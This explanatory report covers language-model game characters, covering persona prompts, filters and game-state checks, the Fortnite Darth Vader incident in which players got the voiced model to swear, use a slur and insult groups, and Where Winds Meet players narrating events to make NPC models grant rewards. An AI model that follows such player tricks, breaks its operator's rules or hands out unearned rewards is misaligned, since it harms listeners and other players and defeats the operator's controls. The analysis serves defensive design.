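# Language-model characters in games and consumer products: how people get past their limits, and how the risks are mapped

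## How a language model becomes a game character, and what can be attacked

A non-player character (NPC) is a game character controlled by software rather than by a player. *Large Language Models and Games* (Gallotta, Todd and colleagues, 2024) lists pets, allies, enemies, merchants, quest givers and bystanders among NPC roles. For decades, writers scripted every word these characters spoke. Since about 2023, developers and researchers have been connecting some of them to large language models (LLMs), programs trained on very large amounts of text that produce language by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A player can then question a detective or haggle with a merchant in ordinary words, often aloud, and hear an unscripted answer. Talking toys and the assistants on shop websites work in much the same way. The companies that run these products want the model to stay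 in a narrow role, but people regularly try to make it break that role.

### Written lines and generated lines

Scripted dialogue usually takes the form of a tree. Epic Games' *Creating Conversations in Unreal Editor for Fortnite*, which covers an editor people use to build their own Fortnite games, explains the tree with a small quest. An NPC asks the player to hand in an essay for them because they would rather play hackysack. The player can agree and earn five gold, or refuse and lose the NPC's help in a later quest. Each line sits in its own box, arrows join the boxes, and some boxes trigger events in the game. Someone can read the whole tree before release, however large it grows.

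A generated character has no fixed list of lines. Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026) presents the company's newer tool as an alternative to dialogue trees. The creator describes who the character is, and the model produces the lines during play. Creators can sample those lines beforehand. Epic Games' *Using the Prompt Editor Tool in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* describes a window for chatting with the character and generating test replies in bulk. These samples show what the character usually does, but they are a poor guide to how it will respond to a player who has spent an hour trying to get an unusual reply.

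*LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026), a review that screened 377 papers and analysed 42, describes the same difficulty for studios, which need content review to give consistent results. Even with the model's randomness set to zero, a small change in the context can change the reply. The company behind the model may also update or retire it after the studio has finished testing. Three of the 42 papers avoid the problem by generating dialogue before release. One of them describes a system called BPST, in which the model writes each line in several emotional tones and a simple algorithm chooses among them during play. Generating dialogue in advance lets a reviewer read every line, but the character cannot answer unforeseen questions.

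### One spoken exchange, step by step

In an example from Epic's announcement, a player who wants to enter a tournament must reach a certain level and then convince an NPC that they are worthy. If they succeed, the city gates open. The system goes through many steps between receiving the player's sentence and opening the gates.

The player presses a key and talks. In the sample code of Epic Games' *Add an NPC to a Conversation in Unreal Editor for Fortnite*, every player in the space shares one voice channel with the NPC, so the gatekeeper may hear several players at once. Software then has to convert the sound into a form a language model can use. Epic Games runs its own models, which take in the audio directly and write text. Other designs transcribe the speech first. *What Can I Do for You* (2026), a study of a companion in a virtual-reality puzzle game, used the speech recogniser Whisper.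 *Symbolically Scaffolded Play* (Figueiredo and Elumeze, 2025) used a Microsoft service for a detective game in which players interrogate two suspects. Transcription gives the developer a text to inspect, but it also allows a misheard word to be passed on to every later step.

Next the software assembles the model's input. It starts with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which come before anything the user says. The system prompt contains the persona, a written description of personality, knowledge and limits that makes the model speak as the gatekeeper. Epic Games asks creators for a personality prompt and a knowledge prompt, and advises them to give the character a clear identity, supply some catchphrases and repeat important facts. Creators write restrictions in the same place, also in plain English, such as a limit of ten words per answer.

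A player's current level has to come from the game state, because a persona written in advance cannot include it. The game state is the game's record of what is true in it, such as items held, quests finished and doors open. Epic's creators can add and remove prompts while the game runs. The virtual-reality companion queries the game engine for the positions of stones, doors and the player, and the model can use these to infer that a stone on a pressure plate will unlock a door. Mian and colleagues found some grounding in game state in 29 of the 42 papers they examined.

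The model's input must also include the conversation so far, because the model keeps no memory between replies. Epic Games' *ai session* describes a history that the software compacts automatically as it grows. The session clears after each round, which limits how long a player's influence can last. Within a round, though, that influence can spread to other characters. According to Epic Games' *NPC Persona component*, the software copies conversation history to every session in a shared voice channel, so a remark to a gatekeeper can become part of the model's input when it plays a guard across the yard.

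The model now writes a reply, and a filter, which is a separate check on what goes into or comes out of the model, examines it. Epic sends creators one signal when the character begins speaking, before moderation has finished, and another that reports the final message, which is either the original or a canned replacement. *CriticaLLM* (2026) checks the input instead. One model runs a tabletop-style adventure as game master, and a separate "judge" model validates what the players type.

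A synthetic voice reads out the reply. Figueiredo and Elumeze sent each sentence to the voice as soon as the model had finished it, so a suspect started answering while the model was still generating the rest. Players wait less, but a filter that needs the complete reply can't check it until after the voice has started speaking.

To open the gate, the model must also return a structured output, a fixed-format value such as "quest complete" that the game's code can act on. The creator defines the fields, describes in English what each one is for and when the model should fill it in, and names the code that runs when the value arrives. Epic Games' *Create a Persona in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* suggests locking part of a game until the model judges that a player knows a password or the answer to a riddle. If the code relies only on the model's output, a player can open the gate by persuading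 the model. If the code also checks the player's level, as in Epic's example, the player can't get around that check by talking to the model.

### Why a persona guides without enforcing

The gatekeeper's instructions, the facts about the game, the history and the player's latest words all reach the model as a single sequence of tokens. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares language models with databases. Attackers used to type commands into web forms, and careless websites passed them to the database, which ran them. Programmers can prevent this with queries that mark the visitor's text as data, so that the database never runs it as a command. A language model, however, predicts the next token from everything before it, and nothing in that mechanism separates instructions from other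 text.

Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes a similar problem in older telephone networks. They carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. In the 1980s, a system called SS7 fixed this by giving the control signals their own channel.

Researchers are trying to build something like that second channel. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) uses labels made of reserved tokens that ordinary text cannot form, so a player could not forge them. The model is trained to follow only what the software has explicitly marked as an instruction and to treat all other text as material to read, however it is phrased. Training makes this behavior very likely but does not guarantee it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly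 describes the simpler markers in common use as helpful but not a hard security boundary.

A persona therefore makes some replies much more likely than others, which is usually enough to keep a character in its role. In *Collaborative Quest Completion with LLM-driven Non-Player Characters in Minecraft* (2024), one player asked an NPC named Elena about the outside world, and Elena declined to discuss anything beyond the game's story. But a persona can also fail without an attack. A Fortnite creator reported in the forum post *[persona] Can't prevent AI from NOT addressing the player* that a character kept calling the player "unknown user" despite an instruction not to address the player. In the live game, the filter then blocked the phrase and replaced the line with a stock refusal. The persona failure was thus followed by a false positive, in which a filter blocks an acceptable message. The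 creator could not have anticipated this because the test window did not show the filter's intervention.

Researchers have nonetheless relied heavily on the persona to keep characters safe. Mian and colleagues found that 37 of the 42 papers depended on role instructions in the system prompt for this, and that only two built working runtime guardrails into the system.

### Jailbreaks, injections and four ways to fail

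A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce what its developer or operator has forbidden. Prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction even though its source has no authority to instruct the model. Blue41's *Prompt Injection 101* notes that people often use the two terms interchangeably. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from OWASP, a nonprofit that catalogues software risks, defines injection to include any prompt that changes a model's behaviour in unintended ways.

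The narrower meanings are useful in games because they draw attention to where the text came from. A player who persuades the gatekeeper to say something obscene has jailbroken it. If someone hides an order in an item's name, and the gatekeeper's model reads the name along with the other game facts and follows the order, that is an injection. The person harmed may be a different player who never said anything odd. Mian and colleagues list in-game text as an unsolved problem and warn that in a multiplayer game, one hostile player could alter an NPC's state for everyone who meets it later in the session. An attack can be both an injection and a jailbreak if the hidden order is to do something forbidden.

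A system's attack surface is the set of points where someone can put something in, get something out or change what the system does. For the gatekeeper, this includes the microphone, the item names, the shared history and the value that opens the gate.

What comes out of a successful attack matters more to an operator than which technique produced it, and here four outcomes need separate treatment.

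The most visible problem is forbidden speech, such as slurs, sexual content or dangerous advice. It hurts the listener and the brand, and it makes an age rating hard to promise, since a model can say almost anything. An output filter has a fair chance of catching it.

A filter that looks for abuse would miss leaked information, because a leak can be polite. The gatekeeper might recite its system prompt or give away the password or the ending of the story. The reliable protection is to keep the secret out of the text that the model reads.

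A wrong change to the game state can do damage even if the character's dialogue is faultless. *State-Inference-Based Prompting for Natural Language Trading with Game NPCs* (2025) describes merchants whose model may misread casual chat and skip to payment, even when the player isn't trying to trick it. *CriticaLLM* points out that when a player causes such errors on purpose in a shared game, this also undermines the rules and harms other players. The damage depends largely on what the model's output is allowed to do. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (2026), the prompt asks the model for a single digit from 0 to 3, which selects the enemies' strategy, and an invalid reply leaves the previous strategy in place. Someone who fully controlled that model's replies could only choose among four strategies that the designers had already approved.

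Out-of-role use means using a narrow character or assistant for something unrelated to its job, such as asking a game's gatekeeper for help with algebra homework. The reply may be harmless and even correct, but the operator still pays for it, and in a game the character has stepped out of its role.

### How a game differs from a chatbot

Chatbot users have chosen to talk to a language model, whereas players come to explore or fight and encounter the model as a character. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) reports interviews with two people who had played for months alongside LLM characters in a multiplayer game. One called the character "my child" and insisted that its personality stay the same. Two interviews are weak evidence about players in general, but they suggest why a lapse that would be a minor annoyance in a chatbot can spoil a game.

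People also learn to test limits by playing games. Players jump at walls to see whether they are solid, and they test characters the same way. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on the chatbot site Character.AI, has a category for "boundary-testing play", which includes insulting the characters and trying to make them swear. Mian and colleagues report that players of Vaudeville, a mystery game with LLM suspects, jailbroke the characters and shared working exploits with each other. In some games, manipulating the model is the goal. Gallotta and colleagues describe *Gandalf*, where the player tries to trick a model into revealing a password, and *1001 Nights*, where the player wins by getting a king to say the name of a weapon. So the attacker is often a player who is enjoying the game. Players also enjoy showing others their successes, and a recording,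 such as those of Fortnite's Darth Vader swearing, reaches far more people than the original conversation.

Many of those people are children. Epic offers a parental control for conversations with AI features. But of the research systems that Mian and colleagues reviewed, one was for children, and nobody had stress-tested it against hostile input.

Developers also have to consider speed and cost. In the few papers that measured response time, frontier models on remote servers took between 2.6 and 15 seconds, while games usually aim for less than one. Those figures come from the GPT-4 generation, but in April 2026 Epic still described its response times as slower than it wanted for the final release. Extra safety checks add to the delay. Mian and colleagues calculate that a game with a million daily players who each have 50 exchanges with NPCs would make 50 million model calls a day. Both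 speed and cost push developers towards smaller models, which 14 of the 42 papers in the review present as a remedy. One team that ran a small model locally found it too weak to give its characters distinct personalities, but no paper in the review measured how much quality is lost by using a smaller model.

### On a server or on the player's machine

When the model runs on a server, the company can keep the system prompt, the filter and the logs on its own computers, so players can probe them only by talking to the character. If a trick starts to spread, the company can release a hotfix, a small correction that doesn't wait for the next full update, and change every copy of the gatekeeper at once. The company also pays for each reply, and the player's voice has to be sent from their home to the server.

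Running the model on the player's machine removes the charge for each reply and the need for an internet connection. NVIDIA supplies tools for this, and the available models include Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. TweakTown's *NVIDIA launches ACE Game Agent SDK Beta for in-game AI companions* (2026) reported that in June 2026 NVIDIA released a test version of a kit for in-game companions that run on its graphics cards without the cloud. How well this works depends on the hardware. In the combat game with the four strategies, a seven-billion-parameter model running on an ordinary processor typically took 5 to 30 seconds to return one digit.

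That combat game, which runs its model locally, also exposes its data to the player. Every five seconds the game writes its state to a file, then reads back the strategy, and the player can open the file and perhaps edit it. The developers chose a local model so that no game data would go to an outside service, which protects the player's privacy. Moving only the model to a server would still leave the game's files exposed. Figueiredo and Elumeze used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which runs remotely, but their game loaded its prompts from text and data files, and the entry for one suspect lists the phrases that make him more cooperative. In a commercial release, a player who found that file could solve much of the interrogation without asking a question.

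Developers can pack or encrypt such files, but the game has to unpack them to run, and a determined player can watch it do so. Players can also remove a filter that runs on their own machine. In a single-player offline game, cheating may spoil the game only for the player who cheats. If the gate leads to a tournament with other people, a server has to check the player's level itself, whatever the local model has returned.

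## Darth Vader in Fortnite: a voice character made to swear

Fortnite is an online shooting game in which players, alone or in squads, fight until one side is left. On 16 May 2025 its developer, Epic Games, added a Darth Vader character who could talk with players aloud. The language model that generated his replies ran on remote servers. Epic had to release its first fix the same morning.

### The first morning

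Epic Games' *This Will Be a Day Long Remembered* (2025) announced Vader as an "experimental feature". He first appeared as an enemy. A squad that beat him could recruit him, and its members could then take turns pressing a button to talk to him. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated his replies, and ElevenLabs' speech model, Flash v2.5, converted them to speech. The voice imitated James Earl Jones, who had voiced Vader in the films and died in 2024. Disney, which owns Star Wars, said the companies had consulted Jones's family closely and developed the feature with a focus on "transparency, consent, and safety".

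According to PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* (2025), the update went live at 7 am US Eastern time. By 8:30, people on X were sharing a clip in which the streamer Loserfruit swore at Vader while asking an ordinary question. He repeated her words and told her that such vulgarity did not become her, and her squad laughed. About 40 minutes later, another user posted a clip in which Vader appeared to use a homophobic slur. At 11:19, Epic announced that it had "pushed a hotfix immediately" and that "this shouldn't happen again".

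Epic told a reporter from the games site Kotaku that the hotfix went out within 30 minutes of the swearing in the game, a more exact figure that GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader* (2025) and Nintendo Life both repeated. If so, Epic had repaired the first fault by about nine o'clock and announced the repair more than two hours later. The clip of the slur would then have appeared after the repair, although the players may have recorded it earlier. The Wall Street Journal, in an article that To Vima reprinted, also reported that the fix took half an hour, and said that players found a way to make Vader curse within minutes of the launch.

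### Three layers of protection

Epic released the character with safeguards. Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up* reported that Gemini had configurable safety settings and that Epic's team had added system instructions and filters to prevent replies that broke Epic's community rules or could harm players.

The model's supplier provides the safety settings, but the customer can adjust some of them. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes built-in protections against severe harms, such as child exploitation, that developers cannot switch off. Other filters cover harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content, and the developer chooses how readily each one blocks a reply. Swearing came under the adjustable hate speech filter, because Google defined that category as content that is "rude, disrespectful,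 or profane". A strict setting there would suit Vader poorly, because the character is rude and disrespectful.

The system instructions defined Vader's persona and what he was not allowed to do. The filters were a final check that could in principle catch a reply that broke those rules.

Players heard the expletive, so it got past all three layers. Epic did not say which layer was at fault in either of its two public posts that day. The instructions are the easiest layer to judge because Fortnite leakers, who search the game's files for unannounced material, published parts of them. According to GamesRadar+, Vader was instructed to "never say or repeat any offensive word". The model broke that rule in Loserfruit's clip.

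The persona may have contributed to the swearing. A stern Sith Lord would scold a foul-mouthed apprentice, and an easy way to scold someone is to quote what they have just said. Vader could therefore swear while staying in character and disapproving of the language. *Fortnite AI Darth Vader Just Dropped an F-Bomb*, from ComicBook.com, notes in his defence that he was only repeating the players' own words. But a player who can get a character to repeat things can make it say almost any word without an elaborate trick.

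The final check is harder to assess because the leaks concern what the model was told. In June, Peters reported in *A lot more AI characters are coming to Fortnite* that Saxs Persson, who runs Epic's Fortnite ecosystem, called the swearing a "learning experience" and said the team had built multiple layers of safety checks. His comments don't explain why the check let the expletive through, but the leaked rules suggest one possibility.

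### Four faults that need different repairs

MeinMMO's *In Fortnite you can now talk to Darth Vader using AI* (2025) listed nine swear words that Vader was forbidden to say. One appears as both a noun and an adjective, but the expletive in Loserfruit's clip appears only in its basic form. Vader said the "-ing" form, which would have passed Epic's filter if it used the same list and compared whole words.

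That is a guess about the filter. The same gap in the written instructions should have mattered much less, because a language model that reads one form of a swear word hardly needs the others listed, while software that compares strings of letters does. A programmer can make the software search for the forbidden letters inside longer words, but this produces false positives. A filter built that way from MeinMMO's list would flag the English town of Scunthorpe and the novelist Charles Dickens. Such a crude filter is acceptable for Vader, because few players will want to discuss Dickens with him, but it would not be for an English homework assistant.

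PC Gamer also saw signs that players could get Vader to say joke names, which look ordinary in writing but sound obscene aloud. A text filter with a complete list of swear-word spellings would still miss them, because the text contains only a first name and a surname. Epic could list the best-known joke names, or compare words by sound, which would also block some people's real names. In a text-only game, players have to notice the joke themselves, but here the squad hears Vader say it.

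The slur had a different cause. Epic said publicly that Vader "was replying to the player's prompt around 'carcinogens'". PC Gamer inferred from Vader's wording in the clip that the player had asked about a term with a harmless regional meaning. The model could treat the request as a vocabulary question and answer it, while listeners heard an insult to gay people. GamesRadar+ was unsure whether someone had edited the clip, but Epic did not dispute that Vader made the remark.

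Epic's explanation is plausible, and it shows why a more intelligent filter is not always better. A filter that considers context might accept the word's harmless meaning for the same reason the model did. A plain ban would block the word whatever excuse the player gave, and it would take almost nothing away from this game, because Vader doesn't need the word in either sense.

Word bans cannot stop the remaining fault, remarks that offend without using a forbidden word. In examples Kotaku collected, Vader told one player, "Your performance thus far suggests you are adopted." Asked about Pride Month, he called it a "peculiar concept" and told the player to go on clinging to their delusions. Game File reported that when another player asked whether he spoke Spanish, Vader called it "a useful tongue for smugglers and spice-traders".

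Vader's personality is mostly contempt, and he seems to have applied it to whatever subject a player raised. That contempt is funny and true to the films when directed at rebels or a player's bad aim, but it insults real groups when directed at adopted children, Spanish speakers or gay people. PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025) also describes clips in which he made offensive remarks about LGBTQ+ people and referred to pornography and to the criminal allegations against a rapper.

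Epic could bar Vader from such subjects, and it had already barred several. But these bans also depend on the model obeying them. GamesRadar+ describes another clip in which Loserfruit got him to discuss romantic partners, although his rules excluded romance. A second model could judge the meaning of each finished reply, but it would have to tell an in-character sneer from a real insult, perhaps on a subject nobody had thought to test.

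### What a hotfix can repair

According to Kotaku, Epic patched expletives out of Vader's vocabulary. Epic did not publish the change, so it may have altered the filter, the instructions or both. If it blocked particular words in the output, the fix works for those words however the player brings them up, and an engineer can test it in a minute.

Banning one slur leaves the cause in place, because Vader would still repeat what players said to him. Players could move on to another word, such as one with a second meaning, and the ban would not stop contempt expressed in clean language. Taylor-Hill's *Epic is Rushing To Patch AI Darth Vader Slurs in Fortnite* reported that day that Epic was quick to fix each slip, but players kept finding ways around the rules. Epic's promise that "this shouldn't happen again" is reasonable for the word in Loserfruit's clip, but it was unlikely to hold for Vader's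 speech in general.

Persson defended the approach to Peters, saying that Epic does its best on day one and prepares to "surround the problem" with fixes as fast as it can. Epic needed some plan of this kind because so many people were trying. Ten million players spoke to Vader at least once, according to Epic's figure in the Wall Street Journal article. If only one in 100,000 of them had obtained a clip worth posting, there would still be 100 clips. No test team could try as many conversations before launch. A fast repair limits how many players can repeat a trick, but it doesn't remove recordings that players have already posted, and the first was on X by 8:30.

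### Penalties, permission and reports

Epic told Game File that Vader will also eventually leave the squad if a player repeatedly tries to make him violate his settings and instructions, and that the player cannot recruit him again in the same session. This suits Vader's impatient character. It removes an ally without affecting the player's account, and it stops the player from generating more paid replies.

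The penalty slows down one persistent person but does little about a streamer who gets a clip on the first or second try, or about thousands of players who each try once and share what worked. It also depends on the system recognising an attempt, and an innocent player flagged by mistake would lose an ally in the middle of a match. Because the whole squad shares Vader, one member could presumably make him leave the squad, by accident or out of spite. Epic does not explain in its statement how it handles that case.

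The main protection for younger players was parental permission. Disney said that children under 13, or under their country's digital age of consent if that is higher, would need a parent's agreement to talk to Vader. ComicBook.com reported that the feature was off by default for players who already had parental controls. Epic Games now offers a parental control for AI features that explicitly covers conversational characters in Fortnite. Parents can use it to decide whether a child may talk to the character, but it doesn't affect what the character says once they agree. In most countries a 14-year-old needed no permission, and anyone could watch the clips.

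Players could report Vader from the first day, using a "Report Conversation" button in the voice channel or an ordinary bug report. Epic has since added a "Conversational AI" category to the report menu. Epic Games' *Can I report something an LLM-powered character says in Fortnite?* tells players to choose it and says that Epic's teams review the reports.

Player reports matter more here than in most games because Disney also said that Epic stores neither the audio nor the transcripts of conversations with Vader. That is good for privacy, particularly children's, but without records Epic cannot search past conversations to see how often a fault occurred. It has to rely on players' complaints and boasts. Epic announced both of its public repairs that morning in replies to clips on X, so the boasts seem to have served as reports.

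### The rules in the game's files

Anyone who could search the game's data could read at least some of Vader's instructions without tricking him into reciting them, even though the model ran remotely. Game File reports that a person who inspected the game's AI code found written prohibitions on romantic and sexual language, politics, negative body image, human trafficking and child exploitation, among other subjects. Kotaku credits the leaker Wenso with finding bans on gambling and on talk of V-Bucks, Fortnite's currency.

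The rules reflect the companies' worries about both their commercial interests and the player. MeinMMO lists a limit of two lines from any work outside Disney and Star Wars. Insider Gaming's *Fortnite Has Added Darth Vader AI to the Game* says that Vader was to direct players who seemed depressed, anxious or sad to professional help. The same article mentions that Epic banned him from discussing harm to "children or younglings", which covers a famous part of his own story, because he kills younglings, who are child trainees, in one of the films.

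Someone who wants to embarrass the character can use such a list for ideas, because it names the subjects that would make the best clips, and a careful reader can look for what it omits. Still, there is no sign that the leak caused the swearing. Loserfruit only had to swear, which players of online games do without having read the files. The leak also helped outsiders see that Epic had foreseen the problem and forbidden it in plain English, and that the prohibition had failed.

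The Vader character may also have revealed unreleased content. *Fortnite x One-Punch Man Leaks Thanks to Darth Vader*, also from ComicBook.com, reports that a leaker heard him describe a bald figure in a yellow and red suit, which matched no costume then in the game. Players took it for the hero of the anime series One-Punch Man. The article treats this as an unconfirmed rumour, and a language model can easily invent such a description. If the description was real, text about an unreleased product had reached the model, and a filter for bad language would not be designed to block it.

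### A borrowed voice

Every clip involved Disney's best-known villain and the voice of Jones, who had died and could not respond. If Epic had invented a villain and hired an unknown actor, the same morning would have produced only a short joke about a game. Jones's family had approved the project in the hope that "fans of all ages" would go on enjoying the character. PC Gamer's writer found the result disrespectful whatever rights Jones had signed away, and Kotaku's objected to hearing a renowned performer's voice recite internet memes. Someone who comes across a clip without context hears what sounds like Jones using a slur he never said.

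SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, also objected, but over labour. According to Proskauer's *SAG-AFTRA Strikes Back* (2025), it filed a charge against Epic's subsidiary Llama Productions on 19 May. The union alleged that the company had replaced performers' work with AI without giving notice or bargaining over terms.

Disney controls its characters closely. According to the Wall Street Journal article, when several of its princesses share a lunchbox, the designers must point their eyes in different directions so that each seems to be in a world of her own. Yet the Vader it licensed to Fortnite would discuss anything. Some of his remarks would pass any safety filter and could not hurt a child, but a licensor might reasonably mind them. He told one player that Anakin Skywalker had been a student of his, when in the films Anakin is Vader. Beside an officially licensed Jeep in the game, he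 called the Force "a far more potent ally than any Jeep Wrangler".

Accounts differ on whether the incident damaged the partnership. Dexerto's *Epic disputes Disney Fortnite slowdown after Darth Vader AI incident* (2025) summarises the Wall Street Journal as saying that it made Disney more cautious about a larger joint project. The article as To Vima printed it only calls the Vader experiment "fraught" and mentions it alongside complaints about slow decisions at Disney, without saying that one led to the other. Tim Sweeney, Epic's chief executive, rejected the reporting and said that work with Disney on projects like Vader had moved at about ten times the usual speed. Sweeney has an obvious interest in saying so, and the Journal's sources were anonymous, so the business cost remains unknown.

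### Was it harmless?

Many people laughed at the clips, and arguably they were right to. PC Gamer, which was critical of the feature, called a stray expletive "pretty harmless". Loserfruit had said the word first. Game File thought the flood of clips might be effective marketing, and Peters called Vader a huge hit. Epic evidently agreed, since it kept him in the game and within weeks promised to share the underlying technology with people who build their own Fortnite games (Epic Games, 2025).

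Research on young people's use of chatbots gives this view some support. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* describes a Character.AI bully named Alice, with more than 316 million chats, whom one 15-year-old discovered through a video of someone bullying her back. The study treats such characters as opponents to spar with and argues that this sparring continues the way young people have always experimented and performed for each other, but it does not claim that all of this play is harmless. Alice's users also chose to talk to a bully, whereas a Fortnite player may be in a squad with strangers and hear whatever one of them gets Vader to say.

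The defence works for the swearing but not for the slur. A player who curses at Vader and hears the curse back isn't harmed, but a gay teenager who is in the same squad or watches the clip later is the target of a joke they didn't choose. The remark about Pride Month is arguably worse in one respect, because it was presented as Vader's own opinion and contained no banned word to show that it was a malfunction.

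Neither the number of players nor the clips show how much harm was done. The ten million figure counts everyone who spoke to Vader at least once, including those who came because they had seen him swear, and does not measure what they heard. The clips make outrageous replies look more common than they were, because people post those and delete the many dull ones.

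## Where Winds Meet: characters talked into paying out rewards

In *Where Winds Meet*, a Chinese role-playing game, players can receive gifts by in-game mail after talking with a character, whereas nothing Fortnite players got Darth Vader to say changed what they owned. Within two weeks of the game's international release, players had found ways to get the gifts without doing what the characters asked.

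Everstone Studio makes Where Winds Meet and NetEase publishes it. The story is set in 10th-century China and belongs to wuxia, a genre about wandering martial artists. The game came out in China in December 2024 and internationally on 14 November 2025. It is free to play because NetEase earns its money from outfits and other decorations. PC Gamer's *Wuxia MMO Where Winds Meet is full of AI chatbot NPCs* reported around 190,000 people playing at once on Steam soon after the international release. Young's (2026) review in the magazine The World of Chinese, *Let the Wind Take You*, gives a total of 15 million international players.

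### How a chat earns a gift

Most of the game's characters speak scripted lines. A minority carry a marker and open a chat window, where the player can type or say anything. The Game8 players' guide page *Chu Yuan* lists more than 120 of these chat characters. Each has a problem or a request, and a line of text near the chat box hints at what the player should achieve.

All Things How's *Where Winds Meet AI chat turns NPCs into improv partners* reports that each character has a hidden condition for success. The model generates the character's questions and reactions, and the game awards affection once the conversation meets that condition. Affection raises the character's friendship rank, which runs from Stranger to Revered, and a befriended character sends the player items every week. This account comes from players' trial and error, not from Everstone's code, so the details may be wrong.

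Some conditions concern the character's state of mind. Zhao Dali, a guard who thinks he will never find a wife, has to end up believing he has a chance. Li Laizuo, a self-satisfied officer, has to accept orders he would not have chosen, and it isn't enough for him to call the player "leader". Other characters set errands, such as hiding some treasure or coming back with more experience, according to PCGamesN.

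### Success by narration, and success by saying nothing

The characters describe their own gestures in stage directions, such as a sigh or a nod. Players found that they could write stage directions too, and use them to describe events as well as gestures. Notebookcheck's *Players learn how to outwit every NPC in Where Winds Meet* credits a Reddit user called Proximis, who at first "tried to speak normally to the chatbots". Outlook Respawn's *Where Winds Meet AI Exploit Lets Players Skip Quests* describes what Proximis did with Lie Buxi, a character who wants the player to find her missing brothers. Proximis wrote the brothers into the scene, and Lie Buxi treated their arrival as real. Proximis then wrote a similar line about her father, and the game marked the quest as complete.

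In a shared story, each writer usually accepts what the other has just added. If one writes that a door opens, the door is open in the next line. A model cannot reliably tell a player's narration from an event in the game, just as it cannot reliably tell instructions from other text, so players got the characters to accept almost anything. One player told Zhao that he was the father of their character's child, and according to GamingBolt's *What's the Deal With Where Winds Meet's NPC Chatbots?* (2025), he then accepted that the child had died at 25. Kotaku's *Where Winds Meet Players Are Finding Clever And Sexy Ways* (2025) reported that another player narrated a character into a sexual scene. Moderators of the game's Reddit forum removed the screenshot.

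In the other shortcut, a player called Hakkix talked to a character named Barn Rat without adding anything to the conversation. Hakkix offered no argument or object and did not claim to have done the job. Barn Rat eventually thanked the player, ended the chat and handed over the reward. PCGamesN could not tell whether the character was confused or exasperated.

Those words describe a person, and there are more ordinary explanations. Whatever judges the conversation may treat the character's thanks and goodbye as signs that it ended well. Or the condition may be very loose. All Things How's *Why Qin Caiwei Is So Hard to Befriend in Where Winds Meet* suggests that some characters require only that the player stay engaged and leave politely. If Barn Rat is one of these, the check worked as Everstone built it, and the mistake was to attach an errand to a condthat players could meet with good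 manners. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, and a stricter judge would fix the problem only if it's the first.

Neither shortcut works on every character. Qin Caiwei wants to tell her story, and when a player simply declares that they are friends, she tends to reply that they aren't friends yet. Game8 also warns that the same inputs can give different results.

### What the game already knew

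In both cases the game gave out rewards based on the conversation. According to Spilled.gg's *Players use Metal Gear Solid dialogue trick to farm rewards*, the flaw was that the model judged whether a conversation had succeeded, and nothing checked whether the player had completed the objective.

The game could easily have checked many of the errands, because a role-playing game has to store each player's items and progress. For example, comparing two numbers would show whether someone had gained experience since last week. A language model that reads only the chat has to infer this from the conversation, even though the game already stores the answer.

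Lie Buxi's quest is less clear. Outlook Respawn implies that the player could have searched the map for her brothers. If they were there, the game could have recorded that the player had reached them. If they existed only in her dialogue, the game had no such record to check, and players could complete the quest Everstone had set only by talking, so Proximis's solution would be fairly close to the intended one. Zhao's hope of marriage certainly exists only in the conversation, so a model has to judge whether it has been fulfilled.

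Deciding rewards by conversation also causes problems for honest players. All Things How describes characters who answer every farewell with another, so the chat never ends and the player never gets the reward. Li Laizuo can attack in the middle of a conversation if the model interprets a remark as offensive.

### Small gifts, and what larger ones would change

The rewards described in guides are small. Zhao sends a card that adds one point of Musicality, Li sends a book that adds one point of Intelligence, and other characters send currency or common materials. Outlook Respawn calls the rewards "high-value" but doesn't name any. PCGamesN's *Wuxia action RPG Where Winds Meet rockets up the Steam charts* notes that players can avoid the chat characters, and GamingBolt found no effect on the main story. The rewards still give a small advantage, because the points add up for someone who befriends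 dozens of characters and the game includes fights between players.

The same design would be a serious fault if players could trade the gifts, which now stay on the account that received them. Suppose an errand earns one item and takes 20 minutes, but a player can talk the character into handing over the item in one minute. That player could collect 60 items an hour, while an honest player earns three. The item's price would fall towards the value of a minute's typing, so the honest player's items would lose most of their worth. Sellers could open many accounts and have another language model do the typing. By the time the studio noticed, much of the stock would belong to people who had bought it in good faith, and taking it back would punish them.

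Competitive rank raises a different problem, because one player's rise pushes another down. A ranking that depends on a model's verdict would be unfair, even without cheating, if two players could write the same words and get different results.

Retries make this worse. The chat window has a button that restarts the conversation, and the guides recommend using it freely. Suppose a judge wrongly grants a reward in one attempt out of 100, and each attempt is independent. A player who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one false success, and after 300 tries the chance is 95%. That error rate is acceptable for one point of Musicality, but not for a prize that people would write a script to win. The studio could limit attempts, but honest players also need the button when a character gets stuck.

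### Whether Everstone changed the system

Everstone did not mention the chat characters in two public accounts of its priorities. Where Winds Meet's *Hearts Unite as the Winds Meet* (2025), a statement from 23 November, covers network delays, translation, tutorials and performance on the PlayStation 5. In January 2026 the studio listed six improvements it had already made that year and several more it planned. Mein-MMO's summary, *Where Winds Meet hat in 2026 schon 6 wichtige Neuerungen erhalten* (2026), includes a new language and a new fighting style, but no change to the chats.

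The studio does repair exploits. In December 2025 it apparently patched one that let players with bounties on them escape by going offline, according to Foster's *Where Winds Meet Has Fixed The Offline Bounty Exploit*. Real players hunt those bounties, so the exploit hurt other players, and it makes sense that Everstone dealt with it sooner than with a free book from Li Laizuo.

This evidence does not show that the shortcuts still work. A studio can rewrite a system prompt or replace a model on its server without announcing it, and players might notice only that a character had become harder to persuade. In January 2026 Young still found that the AI dialogue "makes it too easy to game the system". There is no comparable evidence for the rest of the year.

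### One fetch quest, built twice

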